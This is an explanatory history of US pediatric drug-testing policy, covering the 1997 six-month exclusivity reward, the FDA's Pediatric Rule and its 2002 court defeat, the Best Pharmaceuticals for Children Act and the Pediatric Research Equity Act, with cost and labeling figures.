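# US pediatric exclusivity: paying drug companies to test medicines already on the market

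## Before 1997: why medicines given to children were rarely tested in them

Pediatric exclusivity is a reward that Congress added to United States drug law in 1997. A company that tests one of its medicines in children, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked, gets six more months without competition from cheaper copies. A 2003 law lets the FDA require many such tests without paying for them. Congress passed both laws because doctors were giving children medicines every day that nobody had properly tested in children. The record of the two laws is also relevant to a newer idea, paying developers of artificial intelligence to run safety tests on models they have already released.

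### How an untested drug reaches a child

A company cannot sell a drug in the United States until the FDA approves it for a particular condition and group of patients, which the company names in its application. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012), the company must show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug is safe and works for its intended use. The label, which is the FDA-approved prescribing information, lists the approved uses, doses and warnings. If the company ran its trials only in adults, the label gives pediatricians little information about using the drug in children.

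Doctors may prescribe the drug to children anyway. Thaul (2008), in *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*, a briefing for Congress, explains that the states and professional associations regulate the practice of medicine, and the FDA has no authority over it. Once a drug is on the market, a licensed physician can, with few exceptions, prescribe it to anyone. Prescribing a drug for a patient group or purpose that the label does not cover is called off-label use. It is accepted medical practice and, according to Thaul, accounts for most prescriptions that physicians write for children. By law, however, the company may advertise only the uses on the label.

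Children's deaths helped bring about the main American drug laws of the twentieth century, but the Institute of Medicine points out that none of those laws encouraged or directed studies in children. In 1972 the pediatrician Harry Shirkey complained that children had become "therapeutic orphans" (Cynthia Connolly, *Creating the "Therapeutic Orphan"*).

A quarter of a century later, the FDA's proposed rule *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers To Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1997) listed the ten drugs that doctors most often prescribed to child outpatients in 1994 without adequate label information for the child's age. Together, the ten drugs accounted for more than 5 million prescriptions that year. Doctors prescribed albuterol, an inhaled asthma drug, most often, with 1,626,000 prescriptions for children under 12. They prescribed the antidepressant Prozac 349,000 times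 to patients under 16, including 3,000 times to infants under one, and Ritalin, for attention deficit disorders, about 226,000 times to children under 6.

### Why a smaller dose is not enough

Scaling down an adult dose by a child's weight or body surface area often gives the wrong dose, because a child's organs and metabolism are still developing and handle a drug differently at different ages. The FDA gave the example of fentanyl, a strong opioid that anesthetists used widely in infants although its label covered nobody under 2. At the same dose per kilogram, a newborn ends up with two to three times the blood concentration of an adult. Within a couple of months the baby's liver matures and its capacity to clear the drug changes, so a dose worked out for newborns does not suit older babies either. Scaling can also give too low a dose. Scientific American reported that a study in 2000 showed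 children under five need higher doses of the epilepsy drug gabapentin than doctors had expected.

The best-known disaster involved chloramphenicol, an antibiotic. One report described 5 deaths among newborns and a later one described 18. The babies' immature livers could not clear the drug, so it built up to toxic levels. Doctors called the result gray baby syndrome. Tetracycline, another antibiotic, stained children's teeth. Sulfa drugs caused kernicterus, a form of brain damage, in newborns.

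Missing information also does less obvious harm. A doctor who is unsure of the dose may give too little, or use an older and weaker drug. If the medicine comes only as a tablet, a parent may crush it over a small child's food, and then nobody knows how much of it the body absorbs. Nobody knows the total harm either. When the FDA issued the final version of its rule, *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers to Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1998), it had received many cases of children who died or suffered but had found no systematic study of the overall toll.

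### How many drugs had pediatric labeling

The usual estimate is that only about 25 percent of marketed drugs had been both studied and labeled for children. Janet Heinrich of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, gave that figure to a Senate committee in May 2001. Her testimony, *Pediatric Drug Research* (2001), also cited a similar estimate from the American Academy of Pediatrics for drugs with any pediatric trials at all. *The Pediatric Exclusivity Provision* (2001), an FDA report to Congress, lists five older surveys, the earliest from 1973. In each, between 71 and 81 percent of drugs lacked adequate pediatric labeling.

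The figure depends on which drugs one counts, since some have no use in children. The FDA thought that only 53 percent of the new drugs it approved from 1991 to 1996 were potentially useful to them. An Academy survey had found pediatric information on the labels of 20 percent of new drugs from the later 1980s, and the FDA estimated that the share could have been as high as 42 percent if the survey had left out drugs that children do not need. So "a quarter" probably makes the gap look somewhat worse than it was, though even 42 percent leaves most of the useful drugs without pediatric information. Vaccines and antibiotics generally had adequate information, but most classes of drug had almost none for children under 2.

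### Why companies left the trials undone

Drug companies told Congress that they intended to sell these drugs mainly to adults and that use in children would bring in little additional revenue, according to Heinrich's summary of the legislative history. Children take far fewer medicines than adults do, so the market was small, and companies already had much of it through off-label prescribing. For example, a successful trial of Prozac in teenagers would have let its maker, Eli Lilly, advertise the drug for them, but doctors were already writing hundreds of thousands of those prescriptions without a pediatric trial.

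Trials in children were also hard to run. Few children have any given disease, and many parents do not want their child in an experiment. Off-label use made recruitment harder still. According to the Institute of Medicine, parents and clinicians hesitate to enter a child in a study when the family doctor can already prescribe the drug, especially if the child might receive a placebo. Small children cannot swallow tablets, so the company might have to develop a liquid. The FDA put the average cost of a new formulation at $1 million, while a trade association reported a range from $500,000 to $3.5 million and development times of up to four years. Companies also worried about lawsuits, because compensation for an injured child may have to cover a lifetime.

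Companies may also have feared that a pediatric trial would turn up a side effect that alarmed adult patients and their doctors, since most of the money came from adult sales. This motive is often suggested and is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin, and the reasons that Heinrich took from the legislative history do not include it. The indirect evidence includes a comment that the FDA answered in *Specific Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (1994). The comment argued that a company might have "good reasons" not to seek a pediatric use even where the data supported one, because the balance of risk and benefit might differ in children and tests in adults might be a weak defense in court if a child was harmed. Later, once companies had begun to run pediatric trials, FDA officials told Heinrich's office that they sometimes had great difficulty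 getting manufacturers to put unfavorable results on the label. That is evidence that companies disliked publicizing bad results, but it is harder to establish whether they had earlier avoided trials for fear of getting them.

### The 1994 labeling rule

The FDA first tried to make pediatric labeling easier to obtain. Since 1979 its regulations had called for a "Pediatric use" section on every label, and many companies thought the wording let them fill it only with results from full-scale trials in children. The 1994 rule stated that a company could instead rely on its adult trials as evidence that a drug works, if the disease runs a similar course in children and adults and the drug has similar effects in both. The company would then add whatever data on dosing and safety in children were needed. Companies had until December 13, 1996 to review their existing data and, if the data were good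 enough, apply for a new label.

The rule did not require new studies. A company with too little data could comply by printing one sentence: "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established."

Companies sent the FDA applications covering about 430 drugs and biological products, out of thousands on the market. More than half were only requests to add the disclaimer. Others contained small wording changes or large amounts of unanalyzed data, and the agency judged that about 75 percent of all the applications brought no significant improvement. Around 65 applications supplied adequate information for every relevant age group and another 35 or so did for some ages, so about 100 labels improved. The rule called only for data that companies already had, so it may not have been able to produce much more than this.

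Persuasion did little better with new drugs. FDA staff urged companies to plan pediatric studies while a drug was being developed, or at least to promise them for after approval. Between 1991 and 1996 companies promised 71 such studies, of which the FDA counted 11 as completed. Of the 16 new drugs approved in 1991 that had potential use in children, 9 had some pediatric labeling when they reached the market. In 1996, 15 out of 40 did, and in 1997, 9 out of 27. These numbers are too small to prove a decline, but they show no sign of progress.

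By August 1997 the FDA had concluded that voluntary efforts were not working, and it proposed to require pediatric studies for certain drugs. In the same document it said that financial incentives could also help but were largely beyond its authority. Congress had that authority, and three months later it chose extra time on the market without competitors as the incentive.

### Why six months of protection is worth so much

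A new drug usually starts with two kinds of legal protection. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention. Exclusivity, which is granted under drug law, bars the FDA from approving certain competing products for a period. A company can earn exclusivity for a drug with a new active ingredient, a drug that treats a rare disease, or new clinical studies of a drug already on sale. The two can overlap, and copies generally can't be sold until both have expired.

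While they last, the company can charge a high price to recover the cost of its research, including research on the candidates that failed. When they end, generics, which are copies with the same active ingredient, enter the market. The maker of a generic does not have to repeat the original trials. It shows that its product is similar enough to the original and relies on the evidence that the first company paid for. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) describes how competition then drives down the average price.

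For the original company, the last months before that fall are among the most profitable of the drug's life, because sales have had years to build up and marketing tends to cost less than it did at launch. Delaying generics prolongs this period for sales to adults as well as children, so the small size of the children's market no longer matters much to how much the company gains.

The FDA made a rough valuation in 1998. It assumed that six more months of protection would bring in extra revenue equal to 25 percent of a year's sales, or half of what the drug sells in six months. It then took off 60 percent for production, administration and marketing. What remains is a tenth of annual sales:

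0.25 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.10

The agency guessed that a drug coming off patent sold $200 million to $300 million a year on average, which makes the six months of exclusivity worth $20 million to $30 million. For each age group, it estimated that a study of how children's bodies absorb and clear a drug would cost $100,000, and a study of whether the drug works would cost $150,000. A company that ran both studies in three age groups and also developed a liquid version for $1 million would spend $1.75 million in total.

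The FDA's estimates of trial costs look too low. Heinrich obtained estimates from the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, which has long experience of pediatric trials, that put a single study of safety and effectiveness at $1 million to $7.5 million. Six months' protection would still cover two or three such studies for a drug with average sales, but not for one with small sales. The FDA also applied its method, using its own low cost estimates, to 85 drugs from applications approved in 1993 and 1994 that would have needed new pediatric studies. The six months were worth more than the cost of all the necessary studies for 56 of the drugs and less for the other 29, which a company looking only at the money would still not have tested in children.

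## 1997 to 2001: the six-month reward and how a company earns it

President Clinton signed the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act on November 21, 1997. The act created pediatric exclusivity by adding section 505A to the federal drug law. A U.S. Senate committee recalled in 2001 that Congress had wanted something that would work better than earlier attempts to get pediatric trials done. Congress set the reward to end on January 1, 2002. It renewed the reward in 2002 and 2007 and removed the end date in 2012, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs*.

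### From proposal to reward

The process usually begins when a company sends the FDA a proposal for pediatric trials. The FDA can also start it, but its staff is small and it prefers to spend time on drugs that a company is willing to test. In 1999 the agency expected to need about 120 days to answer a proposal. Congress made 120 days a legal deadline in 2017, and the FDA has since reported meeting it for nearly 90 percent of proposals.

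If the FDA concludes that new information could benefit children's health, it issues a written request for studies. According to the agency's guidance for companies, *Qualifying for Pediatric Exclusivity Under Section 505A* (1999), FDA staff ask what doctors and parents need to know to use the drug properly in children, and they consider off-label uses as well as approved ones. The written request specifies the type of study the company must complete, the number and ages of the children, the outcomes to measure, the side effects to watch for, the statistical analysis and the date the report is due. Promises made at meetings and ordinary letters from the FDA do not count as written requests. A company that runs good trials of a different design does not earn the exclusivity unless it persuades the FDA to amend the request before submitting its report.

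Under the 1997 law, a drug already approved for the use in question also had to be on a list the FDA published each year to earn the reward. The FDA told Congress that the list confused companies and wasted staff time, and the 2002 renewal abolished it. Since 2012, the agency has had to explain why whenever a request for studies leaves out newborns.

Under current law, the company then has 180 days to say when the studies will start, or to decline and explain why. Congress added this deadline in 2002; the original law had none. The company may legally refuse, but since 2007 the FDA has had to follow up if it still sees a need for the information. If the drug has patents or exclusivity left, the agency must decide whether to require the studies under its separate powers. Otherwise, it refers the drug to a list for publicly funded trials.

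A company that agrees to the request runs the trials and submits the results to the FDA in an application, with proposed wording for the label. It must complete everything in the request to earn the reward, and a promise to finish a study later does not count. A later amendment also requires the company to use a suitable formulation for each age group, such as a liquid for small children.

In May 2001 Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug center, described to senators the two reviews that follow. In the quicker one, the staff responsible for the drug compare the report with the written request point by point and take their findings to an internal board, which decides on the reward. The slower one is the FDA's ordinary review of the data and the label. Woodcock (2001) noted that the board could therefore grant the six months before the label was settled. The 1997 law gave the FDA 90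 days to decide on the reward, or 60 if it had agreed the study protocols with the company in writing. In 2007 Congress lengthened this to 180 days and required the decision at least nine months before the protection runs out, so a company now needs to submit its report about 15 months before that date to be safe. The change gives more warning to generic manufacturers, who had complained that last-minute extensions upset their production plans.

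If the company qualifies, the FDA adds six months to the drug's existing protection. Five years of exclusivity for a new active ingredient become five and a half, and the seven years for a rare-disease drug become seven and a half. A patent still expires on its original date, but the FDA cannot approve generics for another six months.

Duragesic, a skin patch that delivers the opioid fentanyl, is a typical case. Its final patent expired on July 23, 2004, but two subsidiaries of Johnson & Johnson had earned pediatric exclusivity by studying the drug in children, so the FDA held back generic patches until January 23, 2005. For those six months, adults with chronic pain and their insurers could not buy a generic patch. Mylan, which made a generic version, challenged the FDA's decision and lost in the district court and again on appeal, in an opinion by Henderson (2004). It began selling its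 patch in the last week of January 2005.

### Why the reward takes this form

Companies choose whether to seek the reward. The FDA's own proposal to require pediatric trials would have meant policing companies that did not want to run them. A large enough reward gives a company its own reason to start the trials and finish them on time. The drawback is that the company also decides which drugs get tested, by comparing the extra sales with the cost of the trials. A study that the FDA required under other rules could also earn the six months if it met the terms of a written request. The agency proposed narrowing this overlap in draft guidance in 2023.

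The FDA grants the six months whether the drug succeeds or fails in children. In its answers to common questions, also titled *Qualifying for Pediatric Exclusivity Under Section 505A*, the agency explained that the reward depends on whether the company did what the written request asked, not on approval of a pediatric use. For a pediatrician already prescribing a drug off-label, learning that it doesn't work is at least as important as learning that it does. If only successes earned the reward, companies would avoid testing the drugs doctors had most reason to worry about, and they would have a motive to design trials that favored the product. The industry association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), also valued the certainty. Its officials told Heinrich's office that companies could count on the six months once they had completed the requested studies.

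The program's weak point was getting labels changed, because once a company had its six months, the FDA had little left to bargain with. Heinrich's office found that the agency and the companies took more than nine months on average to agree on new wording for the first 18 drugs, and five others had gone more than a year without any change. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the generic manufacturers, who disagreed about most of the program, both asked the government to tie the reward to a label change. Congress didn't do that and instead set a timetable for disputes. If the two sides have not agreed within 180 days of the application, the FDA must now ask for specific changes. The company has 30 days to accept them before the matter goes to an advisory committee, which has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the company still refuses, the FDA may treat its drug as misbranded, which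 makes it illegal to sell.

The third choice was which products get the extra time, which Section 505A did not clearly settle. The FDA decided that the six months would cover all of a company's protected products with the same active moiety, the part of the drug's molecule that produces its effect. The extra time also covers adult uses. If a company sells a tablet, a skin cream and eye drops with the same active moiety and tests only the tablet in children, it gets six more months on all three, provided they still have protection.

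The FDA thought this broad reward best fitted the law's wording and purpose, and used its breadth to justify asking for more studies. A single written request could demand studies of any product containing the active moiety that had significant uses in children. In an example from the agency's questions and answers, children under 6 need a drug as a liquid. The liquid has no protection left, but the same company sells a slow-release version for older patients that is still protected. Six more months of protection on the slow-release version can pay for dosing studies of the liquid. If the reward covered only the product tested, the company would get nothing for those studies.

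Generic manufacturers thought companies were getting far too much protection for one study. Their example was the stomach acid drug Zantac. According to California Healthline's *Generic Drugs*, its maker, Glaxo Wellcome, was studying an injectable form for infants, but the FDA extended protection for every form of Zantac, including the popular over-the-counter version. Two trade associations sued for an injunction in 1999. They argued, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported, that the FDA's reading defeated the purpose of the law because a company could study one product and receive extended protection for the whole line. PhRMA joined the case on the FDA's side. On April 20, 1999, Judge Robertson of the federal district court in Washington upheld the FDA's interpretation in *National Pharmaceutical Alliance v. Henney*.

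The ruling greatly affected the size of the reward. Few companies would have run trials in infants if the reward had been only six more months of sales of an injection used in infants. But the generic manufacturers were right that the arrangement removes any link between what a study costs and what it earns.

Finally, the reward only extends existing protection. The government rewards companies by delaying generic competitors rather than spending money directly, which does not work once generics are on the market. A company can get around this by running new clinical trials of an old drug, which may earn three years of exclusivity for the new pediatric use, plus the six-month extension. But the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive explained in 2002 that companies seldom did this because generics could still enter the market for adults, and doctors would prescribe them to children off-label.

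Many important medicines therefore fell outside the program. Dopamine, which doctors use to treat dangerously low blood pressure, had no protection left, and most older antibiotics were not eligible. Of the ten drugs that the FDA had identified as most often given to children without adequate labeling, six had no patent or exclusivity remaining, and no company had proposed a study of any of them by September 2000. The program could also miss newborns. For safety reasons, the FDA often wants results from older children first, so a company may already have earned its six months by the time a study in newborns is possible. The law allowed a second period for further studies, but only on top of one narrow kind of exclusivity, and no company had used it by 2001.

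### The early response

Companies responded quickly, sending the FDA 191 proposals by September 2000. The agency had issued 157 written requests by then. By April 1, 2001 the number of requests had risen to 188, covering 155 drugs already on the market and 33 awaiting approval. The requests called for 414 studies with more than 23,000 children. The FDA had granted the six months of exclusivity to 28 drugs, and 18 of those had new labels.

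Companies said that they had done or would do at least 80 percent of the requested studies. That figure includes promises, and companies had not kept most such promises before 1997. The completed studies are better evidence, and companies had submitted more than 58 of them by September 2000, less than three years after the law passed.

Not all of this research was new. The first two rewards went to makers of ibuprofen, the fever and pain medicine, on July 1, 1998, seven months after the law was signed. The label changes relied on studies in thousands of infants, which the companies could hardly have planned, run and analyzed in that time. The FDA's guidance allowed companies to use data collected before a written request if it could improve the label. Parents gained useful dosing instructions for babies from 6 months old, but the reward had probably paid more for publishing the data than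 for producing it. By 2000, most of the rewards were going to drugs whose makers had had time to run new trials.

### The first dispute over windfalls

Congress had asked the FDA to report on the program before the law expired. In its January 2001 report, the FDA wrote that pediatric exclusivity had done more to produce pediatric trials and labeling than any earlier measure, and recommended renewal. It also estimated how much delaying generics would cost the public.

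The agency counted 119 products whose makers intended to submit studies and projected that each would sell $710 million a year, on average, when its protection ended. It assumed that generics would eventually take 70 percent of the market at 53 percent of the original price. Buyers would then save about 33 percent of what they had been spending (0.70 × 0.47), and a delay of half a year would cost them half a year's worth of that saving:

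119 × $710 million × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ $13.9 billion

The FDA estimated that the cost would average $695 million a year over 20 years, or about half of one percent of national spending on prescription drugs. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the total was $7.2 billion. When the agency varied its assumptions one at a time, the discounted total ranged from $5.7 billion to $10.3 billion. Sixteen drugs accounted for about half of the undiscounted cost. The agency expected the burden to fall most heavily on uninsured people who paid for their own prescriptions.

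Companies stood to gain more than the public lost, because they would also keep sales that would have gone to generic manufacturers and pharmacies. The FDA estimated their extra sales at $29.6 billion over the 20 years and their extra profit at $592 million a year.

The FDA did not estimate what better labels would save, because few were yet in use, but it repeated a calculation from 1998. Children were hospitalized more often than middle-aged adults for five serious illnesses, including asthma and pneumonia, and closing a quarter of that gap would save $228 million a year. Even savings of that size would cover only a third of the annual cost. The figure leaves out other illnesses and the value of a child's health. But it is little more than an illustration, because the agency had no data showing that better labels would close a quarter of the gap.

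Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed renewal. In *Pediatric Monopoly Extension for Drug Companies Badly Flawed* (July 2001), it called the reward a windfall and proposed that Congress require pediatric tests as a condition of approving any new drug. For drugs already on sale, it wanted the FDA to be able to order tests without granting the reward. It added that, by the FDA's account, the existing law would leave more than 100 drugs important to children untested.

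The size of the windfall depended on what the trials cost, and nobody outside the companies had good figures. Heinrich's office collected three sets of estimates. One came from the child health institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another from PhRMA, which supplied only limited data. The third came from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which had surveyed companies and reported an average cost for each written request. A request typically covered two or three studies.

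The FDA assumed that the six-month reward lets a company keep sales it would otherwise have lost, equal to 70 percent of half a year's sales, and that 40 percent of those retained sales is profit. The reward is therefore worth 14 percent of annual sales (0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40). The last column below divides each cost by 0.14 to give the annual sales at which the reward just covers it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Break-even annual sales |
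|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Study of how the body handles the drug, per age group | $250,000 to $750,000 | $2 million to $5 million |
| NIH | Study of safety and effectiveness | $1 million to $7.5 million | $7 million to $54 million |
| Tufts | All studies in one written request, on average | $3.87 million | $28 million |
| PhRMA | One study | Under $5 million to over $35 million | Under $36 million to over $250 million |

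The true thresholds are higher for a drug with many years of protection left, because the company pays for the trials now and collects the reward much later. At the FDA's discount rate, a ten-year wait roughly doubles the thresholds. Even so, an average product with sales of $710 million would earn about $99 million in profit from the six extra months, far more than most of these trials would cost.

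In November 2001, Public Citizen's *Congress Set to Extend Monopoly Patents for Cipro and Other Top-Selling Drugs* put the total cost of the tests at $727 million and the return at 40 times that. The group probably multiplied the Tufts average by the 188 written requests, which gives $727 million. The ratio of 40 is too high because it compares costs with sales rather than profits. The FDA's figure for profit, about $11.8 billion over 20 years, is about 16 times the cost, or about 8 times if future profits are discounted.

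Even PhRMA's higher cost estimates do not justify a reward of this size. Companies as a group would have broken even only if the 414 requested studies had cost almost $29 million each, close to the top of PhRMA's range. But only a third of the studies tested both safety and effectiveness, the more expensive of the two kinds the NIH had priced.

Individual drugs varied widely around these averages. Heinrich's office found that 7.7 percent of the marketed drugs with written requests had sales above $1 billion in 1999, while 53.5 percent sold less than $120 million. At $120 million a year, the six months would bring in about $17 million in profit, which a few expensive trials could use up. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that the six months had brought in $975 million in extra sales for the allergy drug Claritin, $831 million for Prozac and $648 million for the diabetes drug Glucophage. Researchers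 later measured what companies actually earned, but it was already clear in 2001 that a few best-sellers accounted for much of the money.

A smaller or more targeted reward might therefore have produced most of the same trials. The FDA advised Congress to reduce the incentive, rather than let the program lapse, if lawmakers thought it cost too much. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which supported the program, suggested varying the reward according to how badly doctors needed information about a drug. In a House committee, Democrats proposed either paying companies twice what they had spent on the tests or giving drugs with sales above $1 billion a year only three months of exclusivity. Public Citizen reported that the drug industry rejected both ideas, and that members who voted against the amendments had received nearly three times as much in industry contributions as those who voted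 for them. The contributions may not have decided the votes, since companies also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

KFF Health News' *Lawmakers Support Renewal of ‘Pediatric Exclusivity’ Measure for Drug Patents* described "overwhelming" support for renewal at the Senate hearing in May, from pediatricians as well as the industry. On January 4, 2002, President Bush signed the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA), which renewed the program until October 2007 and provided public money to test drugs that the reward could not reach. Congress kept the reward at six months for every drug, regardless of sales.

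## 1998 to 2003: the duty to test, struck down by a court and restored by Congress

In December 1998, only a year after Congress created the reward of six months' exclusivity, the FDA issued a final rule requiring companies to test many drugs in children, whether or not they wanted the reward. The Pediatric Rule, as it became known, took effect on April 1, 1999, and companies had to start submitting the required studies in December 2000.

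According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA expected companies to choose the most profitable studies, neglecting drugs with small markets and turning down expensive studies in newborns and young children. The reward also didn't cover biological products such as vaccines.

### What the Pediatric Rule required

The FDA presumed that a company would study its new drug in children unless the company justified an exemption. The studies might have to cover every age group from newborns to adolescents. If the drug was a meaningful improvement on existing treatments for children, the company might also have to develop a suitable form, such as a liquid.

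To require pediatric testing of a drug already on sale, the FDA had to show that the lack of pediatric labeling could put children at significant risk. It also had to show either that a substantial number of children took the drug for its labeled uses or that the drug was likely to be meaningfully better for them than the alternatives. The agency generally treated 50,000 patients as a substantial number.

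The rule applied only to uses that the company itself claimed. If a company sold a drug for one disease and pediatricians prescribed it for another, the FDA could not order a study of the second use. Generics were exempt. A company that disobeyed risked a court injunction, fines and, in rare cases, the loss of the drug's approval.

The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons and two advocacy groups, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert, challenged the rule. They petitioned the FDA in 1999 and sued when it turned them down. In *FDA's Pediatric Rule Challenged in Federal Lawsuit* (2000), the Competitive Enterprise Institute objected that the FDA could now demand tests for uses not on a drug's label. Drug companies did not challenge the rule in court. They may have found it easier to accept because a study done under it could also earn the six months of exclusivity.

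### Two repairs to the reward

The suit was still pending when Congress renewed the reward in January 2002. The renewal dealt with two problems from the reward's first four years.

Pediatric exclusivity gave companies no reason to test drugs whose protection had run out. The *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act* (2002) required the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to publish a yearly list of drugs that needed pediatric studies, most of which had no patent or exclusivity left. The FDA can send a written request for those studies to every company with an approved version of the drug. If nobody responds within 30 days, the NIH invites universities, hospitals and research firms to bid for a contract to run the trials with public money. Companies that passed up the request cannot bid. The Institute of Medicine reports that only one company accepted such a request between 2002 and the end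 of 2005.

Congress authorized $200 million for this work in 2002 and "such sums as are necessary" for the next five years, though an authorization permits spending without providing the money. The results are public, and the FDA can press manufacturers to change their labels much as it does under the reward. But if a trial shows that children need a new form of the drug, the agency can only send a nonbinding letter recommending one.

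If the maker of a drug that still had protection declined a written request, the FDA could refer the study to the Foundation for the NIH, a nonprofit that raises private donations. If the foundation had no money, the drug went on the NIH list. In 2004 the foundation raised $4 million for these studies, about what companies had told the Tufts researchers they spent on a single written request.

The other problem was a loophole. The leading case was the diabetes drug Glucophage, whose active ingredient, metformin, was nearly 80 years old. Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Glucophage XR* (2000) reported that Bristol-Myers Squibb's $1.9 billion Glucophage franchise had lost its exclusivity in September 2000. Several generic manufacturers had applications waiting at the FDA.

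That February, however, Bristol-Myers Squibb had applied to add the treatment of children with type 2 diabetes to the label. An FDA letter shows that the company was still submitting material for the application in mid-December, three months after the old protection had ended. Approval of the new use, for patients aged 10 to 16, brought three years of exclusivity, and the pediatric extension added another six months.

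The new exclusivity covered only the use in children, so adults should have been able to buy generic metformin. But a generic normally has to carry the same label as the original, and generic manufacturers could not copy the protected pediatric information. If the FDA could not approve a label without that information, exclusivity for a fairly small group of children would keep generics from everyone for three and a half years, seven times as long as the ordinary reward. At $1.8 billion a year, the company would have sold about $6.3 billion of the drug in that time.

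In *Glucophage*, a speech to the House of Representatives, Pallone (2001) accused the company of lobbying to keep the loophole open. Pallone, a member from New Jersey, agreed that the pediatric research had been useful but thought three and a half years of exclusivity was far too large a reward for it. FDA regulations already let generic manufacturers leave protected uses off their labels, so Pallone saw no reason the agency could not approve the generics at once. The agency had not done so, and Congress was considering a bill to settle the matter.

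Section 11 of the 2002 act bars the FDA from rejecting a generic, or treating it as misbranded, merely because its label leaves out protected pediatric information. The agency can require the label to explain that the drug is not labeled for children because another company has exclusivity, and to include any warnings that children need. *BPCA Section 11 and Pediatric Labeling* (Karst, 2009) lists generic versions of Glucophage, the stomach acid drug Prilosec and the blood drug Agrylin that the FDA approved on these terms. Section 11 did not change the ordinary six-month reward, which does delay generics for adults.

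The repair has a cost, since a generic's label may lack dosing instructions that the trials produced.

### The 2002 ruling

In 2002 the FDA announced that it would suspend the Pediatric Rule, then reversed its decision. Supporters in Congress had started trying to write the rule into law before the reversal and continued afterward, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Reverses Decision to Suspend Pediatric Drug Testing Rule*. On October 17, 2002, Judge Henry Kennedy of the federal district court in Washington declared the rule invalid and barred the FDA from enforcing it.

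Kennedy (2002), in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin*, first considered whether the FDA's general powers over drugs allowed it to require testing in children. A company has to show that its drug is safe and effective for the uses "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in the labeling. The FDA argued that when doctors routinely give a drug to children, its label "suggests" that use, even if the label says that nobody has established the drug's safety in children. Kennedy answered that a label does not suggest a use it disclaims. The FDA's reading would let it regulate any off-label use that a company knew to be common. Courts had rejected a similar argument in the 1970s, when the FDA tried to restrict methadone's distribution because people were misusing it. The plaintiffs had also found a 1992 speech in which David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner,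 told pediatricians that "if an application contains indications only for adults, we're stuck."

The agency's better argument rested on its power over labels. A label can be misleading if it omits important facts about how people customarily use the drug, and children customarily used many of these drugs. Judge Kennedy called the question close. But requiring a company to disclose what it knows is different from requiring it to run new trials or develop a liquid version, and a new drug has no customary use yet.

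Kennedy then compared the rule with the reward, which Congress had chosen over compulsory testing in 1997 and had just renewed. A company that refused to run a study under the reward scheme could go on selling its drug while the government looked for someone else to do the work, whereas refusing under the rule could make the drug illegal to sell. Kennedy concluded that the two schemes were incompatible and that the FDA had to respect the one Congress had chosen.

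This second half of the ruling is less convincing than the first. Congress knew about the rule when it renewed the reward and did not repeal it, and a Senate committee had written in 2001 that a study required by the rule could also earn the six months. Kennedy acknowledged this evidence but thought the legislative history was mixed. Voluntary and mandatory schemes can work together if the mandate covers the studies that the voluntary scheme fails to obtain, which is roughly how Congress later arranged them. The finding that the FDA lacked the power to issue the rule does not depend on this point.

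The FDA had stressed that the companies subject to the rule were not complaining about it. Kennedy replied that this was irrelevant because the court was ruling on the agency's authority. He added that the rule "may well be a better policy tool" than the reward, but that Congress would have to adopt it.

### Congress supplies the power

Legislation to restore the rule already had support. A U.S. Senate committee report (2002) from the same month called the rule an "essential complement" to the reward. KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule* reported that by December the White House also supported the idea, and that drug companies had "generally accepted" the rule. In December 2003 Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA), which put most of the rule into law.

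PREA applied retroactively to applications submitted since April 1, 1999, the day the old rule took effect. It kept the exemptions and postponements that the FDA had already granted, and gave companies a year to submit assessments they had missed. In theory, then, the FDA lost only about 14 months of enforcement because of the ruling, but the Institute of Medicine could find no FDA report on whether companies submitted the missed assessments.

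A company comes under PREA when it asks the FDA to approve any of the following:

- a new active ingredient
- a new use
- a new dosage form, such as a liquid instead of a tablet
- a new dosing schedule
- a new route of administration, such as a skin patch instead of a pill

The law can therefore apply to a drug that has been on sale for years when its maker wants to introduce, for example, a once-a-day version.

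The company must submit enough data to judge whether the drug is safe and effective for the claimed use in every relevant age group, and to set a dose for each group that can safely use it. As under the 1994 labeling rule, adult trials can sometimes supply the evidence that the drug works. The company must test a form of the drug suited to each age group and then apply for approval of that form. The label must report the results even if they are negative or inconclusive. According to the FDA's draft guide for companies, *Pediatric Drug Development* (2023), the company must also submit a pediatric study plan within 60 days of the meeting that follows the second phase of adult trials, unless it and the agency agree on another time.

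### Waivers, deferrals and exemptions

The FDA can waive the requirement for all children or for some age groups if the studies are impossible or highly impracticable, usually because too few children have the disease. For example, it waived studies of Gralise, a drug for the nerve pain that can follow shingles, because children generally do not get that condition. It can also grant a waiver when there is strong evidence that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective in children, and the label must then include that information. It waived studies of Egrifta, which reduces abdominal fat in patients with HIV, on safety grounds because the drug might cause excessive growth in children who were still growing.

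A drug that offers children no meaningful advantage over its rivals can also qualify for a waiver, but only if few children are likely to use it. Finally, a company can obtain a partial waiver by showing that its reasonable attempts to develop a children's formulation failed. The FDA had granted no waiver for that reason by June 2010.

A deferral postpones the studies until after approval. The FDA can grant one when the drug is ready for approval in adults before the pediatric studies are finished, when it wants more safety data before exposing children, or for another appropriate reason. The company must explain the delay, commit to a timetable and report its progress every year. It can ask for an extension, for instance if it has trouble recruiting patients.

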